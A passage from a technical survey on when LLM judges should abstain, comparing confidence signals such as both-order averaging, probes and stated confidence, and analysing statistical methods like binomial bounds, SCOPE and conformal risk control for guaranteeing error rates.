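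|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, individual labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Simulated Annotators improved both calibration and ranking, but imitating annotators accounts for only part of the improvement. On AlpacaEval, five prompts with random labels achieved 85% of the reduction in calibration error and 78% of the gain in AUROC, so most of the improvement there evidently came from averaging over varied prompts. On TL;DR, random labels again gave most of the calibration gain but almost none of the ranking gain, so the content of the labels mattered more there. Individual labels had little advantage over majority labels for ranking on either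 dataset, which is useful because many datasets record only the majority label.

The method also helped weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, it cut Mistral-7B's calibration error from 0.374 to 0.075 and raised its failure AUROC from 0.457 to 0.632, about the same as GPT-4-turbo's token probability achieved. Jung and colleagues also tried sampling several written chains of reasoning and measuring how much their conclusions varied, but this took more computation and performed only about as well as the simpler baselines.

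### Asking in both orders

Many judges favour an answer because of its position. The simplest check is to swap the answers, ask again, and use the agreement between the two verdicts as the confidence. With two calls, this score has only two values, so a threshold can accept either just the consistent pairs or all of them. The score also gives full confidence to a judge that makes the same mistake twice.

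Bidirectional Preference Entropy, or BPE, keeps the probabilities from both calls. Badshah and colleagues take the probability that the judge prefers answer A when A comes first, $p_{\text{fwd}}$, and the probability that it prefers the same answer when A comes second, $p_{\text{rev}}$. They average the two and compute the entropy of the result:

$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{fwd}} + p_{\text{rev}}), \qquad s = -\big[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\big].$$

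The uncertainty score $s$ is zero when the average is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, when the average is one half.

Suppose a judge prefers A with probability 0.95 when A comes first, but only 0.15 when A comes second. Both times, it confidently favours the answer that comes first. The average is 0.55 and its entropy is 0.688, almost the maximum. On another pair the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.91, so the average is 0.93 and the entropy is 0.254. A developer who wants at least 90% confidence would set the entropy limit at 0.325, accepting the verdict on the second pair and withholding the one on the first. A developer who used only the original order would see 0.95 for both pairs and accept both verdicts.

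The benefit here comes from the averaging rather than the entropy. With two possible answers, entropy falls steadily as the larger probability rises, so ranking pairs by entropy is the same as ranking them by the larger average probability. BPE can't distinguish a judge with a strong order bias from one that gives 0.55 in both orders, but abstaining doesn't require that distinction.

Badshah and colleagues compared the signals on non-tied pairs from three sets of human preferences: MT-Bench, RewardBench (a mix of chat, safety and reasoning) and Chatbot Arena (where users vote between anonymous models). The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, the judge that gained most from BPE. Each cell gives the failure AUROC, then the ECE.

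| Signal | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.704 / 0.234 | 0.739 / 0.140 | 0.697 / 0.207 |
| Stated confidence | 0.450 / 0.114 | 0.502 / 0.090 | 0.476 / 0.114 |
| Swap agreement | 0.679 / 0.204 | 0.704 / 0.113 | 0.680 / 0.177 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.600 / 0.182 | 0.627 / 0.130 | 0.608 / 0.176 |
| BPE | 0.777 / 0.174 | 0.809 / 0.103 | 0.744 / 0.169 |

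Stated confidence has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in every column, but it is no better than chance at ranking wrong judgments below correct ones. A developer who chose a signal by ECE would therefore pick stated confidence, which is useless for deciding when to abstain. Across all four judges and three benchmarks, stated confidence had a lower ECE than BPE in 7 of the 12 cases, although the paper states that BPE had the lower error in most of them.

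Swap agreement was better calibrated than token probability in all 12 cases, but it never ranked errors better, presumably because it has so few distinct values. BPE ranked errors better than token probability every time. The gain was large only for Qwen2.5-14B, whose AUROC rose by an average of 0.063 across the three benchmarks. The other three judges gained between 0.004 and 0.019 on average, and the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, gained the least.

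The comparison may be unfair to Simulated Annotators. Badshah and colleagues used the share of five simulated annotators who agreed with the majority, which can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. Jung and colleagues' original formula averages probabilities, which allows much finer distinctions. BPE beat the coarse version with less computation, but the experiment did not test it against the original.

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) retested several signals on new data in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*. Four open models replied to dialogues from three sources, covering emotional support, social chat and reading comprehension, and the researchers collected human preferences on 1,800 pairs of replies. Averaging over both orders of the replies raised the AUC on social chat from 0.692 to 0.743 and on reading comprehension from 0.796 to 0.809, but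 lowered it on emotional support from 0.937 to 0.913. The scores run from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, so this AUC probably measures how well the score predicts the preferred reply and isn't comparable with failure AUROC. A more direct test is the share of pairs the judge could accept with joint risk limited to about 10%, which averaging raised by 3.2 percentage points on emotional support, 0.2 on social chat and 1.6 on reading comprehension.

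### Probes on hidden states

A linear probe uses the judge's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each token, to estimate the probability that a verdict is correct. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes for eight open judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict. Each probe is a linear regression on the activations at the last token, trained to minimize the Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities. The researchers also prompted the judges to express their uncertainty before the verdict so that the probes could detect it.

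The probes need one response from the judge. The strongest competing methods sampled ten responses and measured how often they agreed, which took about ten times as much computation. On new pairs from the training datasets, the probes usually had the lowest calibration error, though agreement among samples matched or beat them for some judges on human preferences.

On unfamiliar benchmarks, whether the probe or stated confidence had the lower ECE depended on difficulty. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle mistake, the probe had the lower ECE for all eight judges (0.077 against 0.145 for Llama 70B). On the easier RewardBench, stated confidence had the lower ECE for all eight (0.027 against 0.106 for Qwen 32B). Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probes are cautious, while high stated confidence looks well calibrated when the judge is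 nearly always right.

These results are weak evidence about ranking, because a probe that gave every verdict the same confidence could also be well calibrated. If that confidence matched an accuracy of 70% on the training pairs, its calibration error would be 0.2 on an easier benchmark where the judge was right 90% of the time. The probes in the study did better than such a uniform probe, since their most confident verdicts were more accurate than those with the highest stated confidence. But they gave high confidence to fewer verdicts, so a fair test would have to compare the two methods at the same coverage. Classifiers on internal activations helped question-answering models abstain, which is a reason to expect probes to rank a judge's errors well, but the main results of this study measure only calibration.

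### How overconfident are judges?

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, the newest from mid-2025, on 350 JudgeBench pairs. With stated confidence, ECE ranged from 0.118 for Qwen3-235B to 0.742 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.393 with stated confidence, and it was worse with token probability (0.451) and with the share of ten repeated verdicts that agreed (0.471).

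The largest of these figures probably overstate the problem. Six of the models have accuracies below 50%, which is worse than random guessing, and Mistral-Nemo's is 20.3%. This is probably because the scoring counts some verdicts as wrong when they change with the order of the answers. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 350 JudgeBench pairs. It was right on 71.7% of them in one order and on 58.3% in both orders, while Tian and colleagues report an accuracy of 63.1%. The ECE was 0.14 in Li and colleagues' study and 0.264 in Tian and colleagues'. Defining a right verdict more strictly lowers a judge's accuracy without changing its confidence, so the judge looks more overconfident. Even by the more lenient definition, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 22% of the verdicts it gave with a confidence of 0.9 or more.

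Much of the variation comes from the task. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Judges show a similar pattern. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.02 on RewardBench and 0.14 on JudgeBench.

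Judges released in 2026 are still overconfident. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Sol whether answers contained specific kinds of error, such as false facts, contradictions or violated instructions. Its confidence was at least 0.9 in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points.

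The same study tested five decision models, which return a probability for each permitted label and write no text. Four of them were less overconfident than GPT-6 Sol, by 4 to 12 points. The fifth, GPT-6 Luna, was overconfident by 18 points. The five models' failure AUROC, averaged over the kinds of error, was only 0.67 to 0.73, with the lowest values for violated instructions. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the choice of model explained 15%. A correction fitted on one dataset may therefore not work on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines this problem for LLM judges.

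GPT-6 Luna was also overconfident on a legal task outside LLM judging. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), it had to pick the correct court holding from a list or abstain. When the list contained no correct holding, it picked one anyway 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91.

### Do stronger judges know their errors better?

Li and colleagues ran the widest test of recent judges. They asked each model for a verdict and a probability for every label, without written reasons. They also included JEV, a commercial decision model. The last column of the table shows the number of errors among the JudgeBench verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or more.

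| Judge | Accuracy, JudgeBench | Failure AUROC, RewardBench | Failure AUROC, JudgeBench | Confident errors, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 0.628 | 0.538 | 4 of 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 0.698 | 0.599 | 36 of 162 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.855 | 0.864 | 5 of 226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 0.894 | 0.907 | 6 of 299 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 0.856 | 0.774 | 5 of 178 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 0.793 | 0.674 | 55 of 292 |
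| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.883 | 0.631 | 30 of 297 |
| JEV | 78.6% | 0.875 | 0.745 | 9 of 138 |

Among OpenAI's models, the ability to rank correct verdicts above errors by confidence rose steeply with accuracy. On JudgeBench, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence was nearly useless for this, as it was for the open models from 2024, whereas GPT-6 Astra's was lower for errors than for correct verdicts about 91% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.91). Reasoning may explain part of the improvement, since the newer models reason before answering and the GPT-4.1 models don't. The figures are also imprecise. GPT-6 Astra's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 because the model made only 24 errors on JudgeBench.

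The share of a judge's errors that it makes with high confidence (0.9 or more) can be misleading. On JudgeBench, that share is 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 3% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini's share is low only because it is rarely that confident. When it is, 14% of its verdicts are wrong, compared with 2% for GPT-6 Astra.

An accurate judge can still be poor at ranking its verdicts by confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as accurate as GPT-5.2 on JudgeBench, but its failure AUROC was far lower, and 10% of its confident verdicts were wrong. One cause is order bias. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed its verdict on 77 pairs across both benchmarks, and its original confidence was at least 0.9 on 40 of them. GPT-6 Astra reversed 23 verdicts, and its original confidence was below 0.9 on all of them.

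Averaging the stated probabilities over both orders largely corrected this. On the two benchmarks together, Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.905, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed, going from 0.896 to 0.894. The AUROC improved for 13 of the 15 LLM judges in the study. Badshah and colleagues present BPE as a method for models that reveal their token probabilities, but these results show that its central step also works with stated probabilities.

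A follow-up test shows that better ranking can come with worse calibration. Li and colleagues had JEV choose among four answers, running it four times on each set so that every answer appeared once in each position. Averaging the four results improved the failure AUROC from 0.815 to 0.854 but worsened ECE from 0.046 to 0.106.

Tests of question answering partly support the claim that stronger models have better confidence estimates. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family and generation. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but scored 0.121 at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, scored worst at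 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 expected from random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%.

The study concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak, because it has the same reported Brier score (0.103) as Claude Opus 4.6, which the study ranks first. The Brier score rewards accuracy and ranking as well as calibration, so larger models may score better partly because they get more questions right.

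Averaging over both answer orders has the strongest evidence as a signal for deciding when a judge should abstain. It improved ranking for most judges in two separate studies, covering models from 2024 to 2026, and requires one extra call. It adds little for judges that seldom reverse a verdict when the answers are swapped, such as GPT-6 Astra. Simulated Annotators also improved ranking, but the evidence comes from older judges and the retest used a coarser version of the method. For recent frontier models, stated probabilities are a reasonable starting point, though developers need to check them on their own task.

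For example, GPT-5.4 had a failure AUROC of 0.912 on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues then gave it 200 general answers and asked whether each contained invented facts, with no reference text to check against. Its failure AUROC on this task was 0.510. It agreed with the human labels on 56% of the answers, where guessing would give 50%, but its average confidence was 0.96.

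## Thresholds that guarantee an error rate

Even when a confidence score ranks errors well, the developer has to choose a threshold. The obvious method is to label a held-out sample, called a calibration set, and take the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts in that sample within the target. Jung and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 as the judge and a target of 90% agreement with people on TL;DR summaries. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 calibration items, the chosen threshold met the target on the test items only 47.5% of the time. On two sets of chat comparisons, with targets of 85% and 80%, the figures were 54.4% and 56.5%.

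### Why a threshold that passed can fail

A small sample can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a threshold has a true selective risk of 12% and accepts 100 calibration verdicts. About a third of the time, 10 or fewer of them will be wrong, and the threshold will appear to meet a 10% target.

Searching for a threshold makes this worse, because the search tends to select thresholds whose error rate on the calibration set was low by chance. If 20 unsafe thresholds each had a 5% chance of passing, and their results were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. In practice, different thresholds accept mostly the same items, so their results are correlated and the effect is smaller. But a developer who accepts a threshold with a calibration error rate right up to the target also leaves no margin for chance, so a failure rate near one half is unsurprising.

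### An upper limit on the error rate

The remedy is to require that an upper limit on the true error rate, not just the observed rate, be within the target. Suppose the developer fixes a threshold before looking at the calibration labels, and it accepts $n$ verdicts. If the items are independent draws from the same source as future items, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is the true selective risk. (The calculation takes $n$ as given, a step that *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) spells out for models that solve reasoning problems.)

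If $k$ of the $n$ verdicts are wrong, the upper limit $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

If the true risk were above $b$, the probability of seeing this few errors would be below $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, $b$ is therefore an upper limit on the risk with 95% confidence. This is the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For 5 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, $b$ is 10.2%, and for 4 errors it is 8.9%. A developer with a 10% target can therefore allow at most 4 errors in 100 accepted verdicts.

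When there are no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$, so the number of accepted verdicts needed to certify a selective risk of at most $b$ is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-b)}.$$

The table gives the result for 95% confidence. Its last column assumes the threshold accepts half of the items, so the developer must label about twice as many.

| Certified selective risk | Accepted verdicts, no errors | Accepted verdicts, one error | Labels at 50% coverage, no errors |
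|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | about 58 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | about 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 5,990 |

Certifying a tenfold lower risk takes about ten times as many labels. Even a judge with a true selective risk of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing the test by getting 299 verdicts right in a row, so a developer who wants to certify a risk of 1% should plan for a larger sample that allows some errors.

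Label errors also limit how low a risk can be certified. If 1% of the reference labels are wrong, a perfect judge will disagree with about 30 of 2,995, and no sample with such labels can certify a risk of 0.1%. For human preferences, where annotators often disagree, even a risk of 1% may be impossible to certify.

### Choosing among many thresholds

The binomial bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance. A developer who tries several and keeps the best needs a further correction. Geifman and El-Yaniv provided one in their 2017 paper on image classifiers, with an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk. The algorithm sorts the calibration items by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds, moving to a looser one if the upper limit is below the target and to a stricter one if it is not. With 5,000 items, the search takes 13 tests. Each uses $\delta/13$ in place of $\delta$,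 so the chance that any of the 13 bounds is wrong is at most $\delta$.

They used a strict $\delta$ of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it classified every image. With a target of 1%, the algorithm chose a threshold that accepted 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of those were misclassified. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0%, and 4.86% of those were misclassified. If the confidence score is too poor to reach the target, the algorithm still returns a threshold and the bound it achieved, which can be far above the target.

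Dividing $\delta$ by 13 covers the tests on one path through the search, but different calibration data would have led the search to other thresholds. The correction is still sufficient if the true selective risk never falls as coverage grows. Otherwise, more than 13 thresholds could produce a false pass.

Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing, which comes from the statistics of clinical trials. The developer lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the labels and tests them in that order, each at the full level $\delta$. The search stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed:

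$$\hat\lambda = \inf\{\lambda : b(\lambda') \le \alpha \text{ for all } \lambda' \ge \lambda\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the target risk and $b(\lambda')$ is the binomial bound at threshold $\lambda'$. Their theorem states that the selective risk at $\hat\lambda$ is at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order makes it safe to test each one at the full level, without a correction for multiple tests. Call a threshold unsafe if its true risk exceeds the target. The search can return an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. The printed proof omits this argument. It establishes the bound for a fixed threshold and then applies it to the chosen one. The theorem still holds if the developer fixes the list in advance.

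Jung and colleagues justify the method by noting that risk tends to rise as the threshold falls. The guarantee holds even when this isn't true, but coverage can suffer. A judge with a few very confident errors may fail at the first, strictest threshold and get no threshold at all, even though a looser one would have passed. The same happens if the first threshold accepts too few verdicts. With a 10% target and 95% confidence, 28 accepted verdicts can't pass even if all are right, so the first threshold has to accept more than that.

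In the experiments, $\delta$ was 0.1, so at least 90% of the runs should have met the target. On TL;DR, the method met it in 90.8% of runs, with 55.7% coverage. On the two chat datasets, it met the target in 91.0% of runs with 63.2% coverage and in 90.2% of runs with 42.6% coverage. These results come from a chain of three judges, so their coverage isn't directly comparable with that of GPT-4 alone.

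*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two other valid procedures. The first tests every threshold in a fixed grid at $\delta$ divided by the number of thresholds, and the developer may then choose any threshold that passes. With 100 thresholds, certifying a risk of at most 10% takes 73 accepted verdicts with no errors, instead of 29. The second chooses a threshold on one labelled set and tests it once on another at the full $\delta$. It needs no correction for multiple tests, but the two sets must be kept separate.

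Some papers omit the correction. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses two thresholds and, in its main experiments, picks the pair with the highest coverage among those whose binomial bound meets the target. The paper acknowledges that this search needs a correction and provides one, but leaves it out of these experiments because the error rates were acceptable without it. The main results are therefore evidence that the thresholds worked on those datasets, but the guarantee does not cover them.

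The same problem arises across experiments. The certificate in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* covers one combination of model, domain, budget and target. A developer who certifies 20 judges separately at 95% confidence could expect up to one false certificate. Guarantees for multi-stage systems may also need extra assumptions. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first narrows the candidates to a set that should contain the right one, then uses fixed-sequence testing to decide when the judge may pick from that set. The combined guarantee assumes that the set omits the right answer less often at higher confidence, which held approximately in the paper's tests but need not hold elsewhere.

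### SCOPE's budget rule

Binomial bounds make the developer accept fewer verdicts than the target would allow on average. SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, tries to recover some of that coverage. It keeps a running total over the accepted calibration verdicts. A right verdict contributes $-\alpha$ and a wrong one contributes $1-\alpha$, and the total must be $-1$ or lower:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} (e_i - \alpha) \le -1,$$

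where $e_i$ is 1 if verdict $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. SCOPE chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies this condition and abstains on everything if there is none. With $n$ accepted verdicts and $k$ errors, the condition is the same as

$$\frac{k+1}{n} \le \alpha.$$

The rule thus adds one imaginary error to the count and requires the resulting error rate to be within the target. The table compares how many errors each method allows at a target of 10%.

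| Accepted calibration verdicts | Observed error rate only | SCOPE | Binomial bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 500 | 50 | 49 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 84 |

SCOPE's margin is always one error, while the binomial margin grows with the sample but becomes a smaller share of it.

Loosening the threshold can break the rule, and loosening it further can satisfy it again. Suppose the ten most confident verdicts are right, the eleventh is wrong, and the next nine are right. At a target of 10%, the total is −1 after ten verdicts, −0.1 after eleven and −1 after twenty, so the rule fails at eleven and holds again at twenty. SCOPE would accept all twenty, which matters for its proof.

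Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) developed the budget rule for question answering in *LEC*. They argue that methods based on confidence limits are often too cautious, and report that their rule accepted up to 9% more admissible answers on TriviaQA than those methods did. Part of that gain comes from a weaker guarantee, since the rule aims to control the error rate only on average over calibration sets.

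### Conformal risk control

Both papers borrow their proof from conformal risk control, a general method for keeping an average loss below a target. It assumes exchangeability. The calibration items $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ and the new item $Z_{n+1}$, each with its label, are exchangeable if for every reordering $\pi$

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_{n+1}) \ \text{and}\ (Z_{\pi(1)},\dots,Z_{\pi(n+1)})$$

have the same joint distribution. Nothing about an item's position then tells the developer whether it is the new one. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are items dealt from a shuffled pool.

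Cheng and colleagues apply the method to LLM judges. Their loss is 1 when the judge accepts a wrong verdict and 0 otherwise, so an abstention has no loss. They choose the lowest threshold $\hat\lambda$ at which

$$\frac{\text{accepted errors} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The denominator counts all the calibration items, including those on which the judge abstains. The method therefore bounds joint risk, whereas SCOPE divides by the number of accepted items. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a short proof, which for this loss runs as follows:

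1. Imagine that the developer also had the new item's label. Let $\lambda^*$ be the lowest threshold at which the judge accepts at most $\alpha(n+1)$ errors among all $n+1$ items.
2. The developer's actual rule counts the new item as an error in advance. Its threshold $\hat\lambda$ therefore also meets the condition for $\lambda^*$, so it is at least as strict.
3. A stricter threshold can only remove accepted errors, so the new item's loss at $\hat\lambda$ is no greater than at $\lambda^*$.
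4. The choice of $\lambda^*$ treats all $n+1$ items alike. By exchangeability, the new item's expected loss at $\lambda^*$ equals the average over all of them, which is at most $\alpha$.

The third step needs a monotone loss, one that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Joint risk has this property, because abstaining on one more item can't add an accepted error.

### What each method promises

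| Method | Quantity bounded | How the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk, fixed-sequence testing | Selective risk | For at least a share $1-\delta$ of calibration sets |
| SCOPE, as its theorem states | Selective risk | On average over calibration sets and new items |
| Conformal risk control, with no loss for abstaining | Joint risk | On average over calibration sets and new items |

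Selective risk is joint risk divided by coverage, so joint risk can be low even when the error rate among accepted verdicts is high. With 999 calibration items and a target joint risk of 10%, conformal risk control allows up to 99 accepted errors. If the judge accepted 500 of those items, nearly 20% of its accepted verdicts could be wrong. At 20% coverage, a joint risk of 10% would allow half of the accepted verdicts to be wrong, the same error rate as guessing randomly between two answers.

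A guarantee on the average risk over calibration sets is also weaker than a bound that holds for most of them. Suppose half of all possible calibration sets led to a threshold with 5% selective risk and half to one with 15%, at the same coverage. The average would meet a 10% target, but half of the developers using the method would exceed it. A developer usually draws one calibration set and keeps the resulting threshold for months, which is a good reason to prefer the high-probability guarantee. The average is more informative for an organisation that recalibrates often and cares about its total number of errors.

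### SCOPE's test results

Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on 2,000 pairs from each of the three benchmarks they used to compare confidence signals. They split each sample in half 1,000 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The confidence signal was BPE, which uses both answer orders. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. Each cell in the table gives the judge's error rate without abstention, then SCOPE's coverage.

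| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.2% / 24.6% | 19.3% / 59.4% | 23.4% / 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4% / 50.4% | 12.6% / 89.2% | 21.0% / 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.6% / 50.2% | 10.6% / 98.3% | 20.8% / 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% / 54.3% | 12.0% / 93.5% | 19.0% / 58.3% |

Coverage depends on ranking quality as well as accuracy. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B have almost the same overall error rate and similar coverage, while Qwen2.5-7B makes only about three more errors per 100 pairs but has half the coverage. The highest coverage, 98.3%, is less impressive because Qwen2.5-32B already came close to the target on RewardBench without abstaining. Stricter targets sharply reduce coverage. At a 5% error target on MT-Bench, coverage was 1.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B.

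These error rates are averages over 1,000 splits, and the rates varied between splits, most of all for Qwen2.5-7B. On MT-Bench, that judge accepted about 246 of the 1,000 test pairs, so sampling variation in the test half alone gives its error rate a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The error rate must have exceeded 10% in many splits.

The paper reports that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a baseline that chose its threshold from the observed calibration error. The baseline used token probability as its confidence score, while SCOPE used BPE. If both had used the same scores, a baseline that took the loosest passing threshold would have accepted at least as many verdicts as SCOPE, because any threshold that satisfies SCOPE's stricter rule also has an observed error rate within the target. The extra coverage must therefore come from BPE.

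### A gap in the proof

SCOPE's theorem states that, for any exchangeable data, the selective risk is at most $\alpha$ on average. Badshah and colleagues note in the main text that the condition need not be monotone in the threshold. The proof in their appendix never addresses this. With $L_i(\lambda)$ for item $i$'s contribution to the running total at threshold $\lambda$, its central step is the equation

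$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n+1}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\hat\lambda)\Big].$$

The appendix attributes this to exchangeability. But the developer chooses the threshold $\hat\lambda$ using the $n$ calibration items and not the new one, so the $n+1$ items are no longer interchangeable after that choice. Rearranged, the equation sets the expected loss on a new item equal to the average loss on the calibration items. It therefore assumes that the search did not favour thresholds whose calibration loss was low by chance, which a proof of the guarantee has to show. If the equation were true, the margin of one error would be unnecessary.

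Wang and colleagues take the same step in *LEC* and cite conformal risk control for it. The valid proof for conformal risk control compares two thresholds and relies on a monotone loss. That comparison fails here because a stricter threshold can also remove correct verdicts, each of which had lowered the total by $\alpha$.

A simple case shows that the theorem is false. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and a judge is wrong 12% of the time, with confidence unrelated to whether it is right. In about 28% of calibration sets, the ten most confident verdicts are all correct ($0.88^{10} \approx 0.28$), which is enough for SCOPE to accept something. Whatever threshold SCOPE chooses, a new accepted verdict has a 12% chance of being wrong, so the selective risk exceeds the target.

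*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives a counterexample to the theorem in *LEC*, which uses the same rule. It constructs a distribution with four bands and calculates the risk exactly over all possible calibration sets, so the violation isn't due to chance variation in a test set.

No change to the margin would make the theorem fully true. Any calibration result from a good judge could also come, by luck, from a judge that is wrong 12% of the time and whose confidence is uninformative. A rule that ever accepts anything will therefore sometimes accept verdicts from the bad judge, and 12% of those will be wrong. The binomial methods avoid this problem because their guarantee may fail for a share $\delta$ of calibration sets. Conformal risk control avoids it because calibration sets that lead to total abstention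 count as zero loss, which lowers the average.

Angelopoulos offers a correction that depends on how stable the chosen threshold is. The developer estimates how much the average loss would change if the threshold were chosen with one item left out, and tightens the target by that amount. In a test on ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 calibration items and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was 0.006. Without it, accuracy on accepted images was just under 90%. The correction applies to a loss averaged over all items, so for selective risk the developer has to divide it by coverage. At 50% coverage, for example, 0.006 becomes 0.012. The printed corollary omits this division.

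Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, bound how far the average loss can exceed the target, without assuming stability. If the developer chooses among $m$ thresholds using $n$ independent calibration items, the excess is at most of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, and they prove that the standard selection rule can't do better in the worst case. For 100 thresholds, their bound is 0.056 with 1,000 items and 0.018 with 10,000. Adding more thresholds raises the bound only slightly, but the bound is large compared with a 10% target unless the calibration set is big.

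The worst case arises only when the confidence score ranks errors badly. BPE ranked them fairly well on all three benchmarks, which is consistent with the small gap between SCOPE's observed error rates and its target. Stated confidence would be riskier because it ranked errors no better than chance in the same tests, where the judges' error rates were mostly well above 10%. Both conditions are close to those of the simple counterexample. A developer can reasonably use SCOPE to choose a candidate threshold, then certify it with one binomial test on fresh labels.

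### What a valid guarantee leaves open

The binomial methods require independent items, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. If a calibration set contains ten comparisons for each of 30 prompts, and the judge's errors tend to cluster by prompt, the 300 verdicts carry much less information than 300 independent ones. An error-free run of 299 verdicts would then not certify a 1% error rate. Sampling one comparison per prompt avoids the problem.

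Both assumptions also require the judge to stay the same. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* applies its guarantee to a complete frozen pipeline, so replacing any component means calibrating again. For an LLM judge, those components include the prompt and the model version. New kinds of items can break exchangeability even if the judge doesn't change.

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the error rate across all accepted items, not to the rate for each kind of item. Suppose 80% of a judge's accepted verdicts are about casual chat and have a 5% error rate, while the other 20% are about legal questions and have a 30% error rate. The selective risk is 10% ($0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 30\%$). A guarantee that the selective risk is at most 10% would therefore be correct, despite the much higher error rate on legal questions.

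A developer can certify each kind of item separately, but this takes more labels. To certify 10% risk for ten kinds at once, with 95% confidence that all ten certificates are right, the developer needs 51 error-free accepted verdicts of each kind, or 510 in total, compared with 29 for a single certificate. The developer would have to seek out rare kinds, because if one accepted verdict in 100 concerns drug doses, a random sample needs about 2,900 accepted verdicts to include 29 of them.

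## Where abstained comparisons go: stronger judges, search, panels and people

When a judge abstains, someone or something else usually has to decide. The judge is then the first stage of a larger system, and the developer needs to know the error rate, coverage and cost of the whole. Suppose the first judge has coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $r$, and a second decision maker gives a verdict on everything the first one withholds. If the second errs on a share $h$ of those items, and the two cost $k_1$ and $k_2$ per item, then

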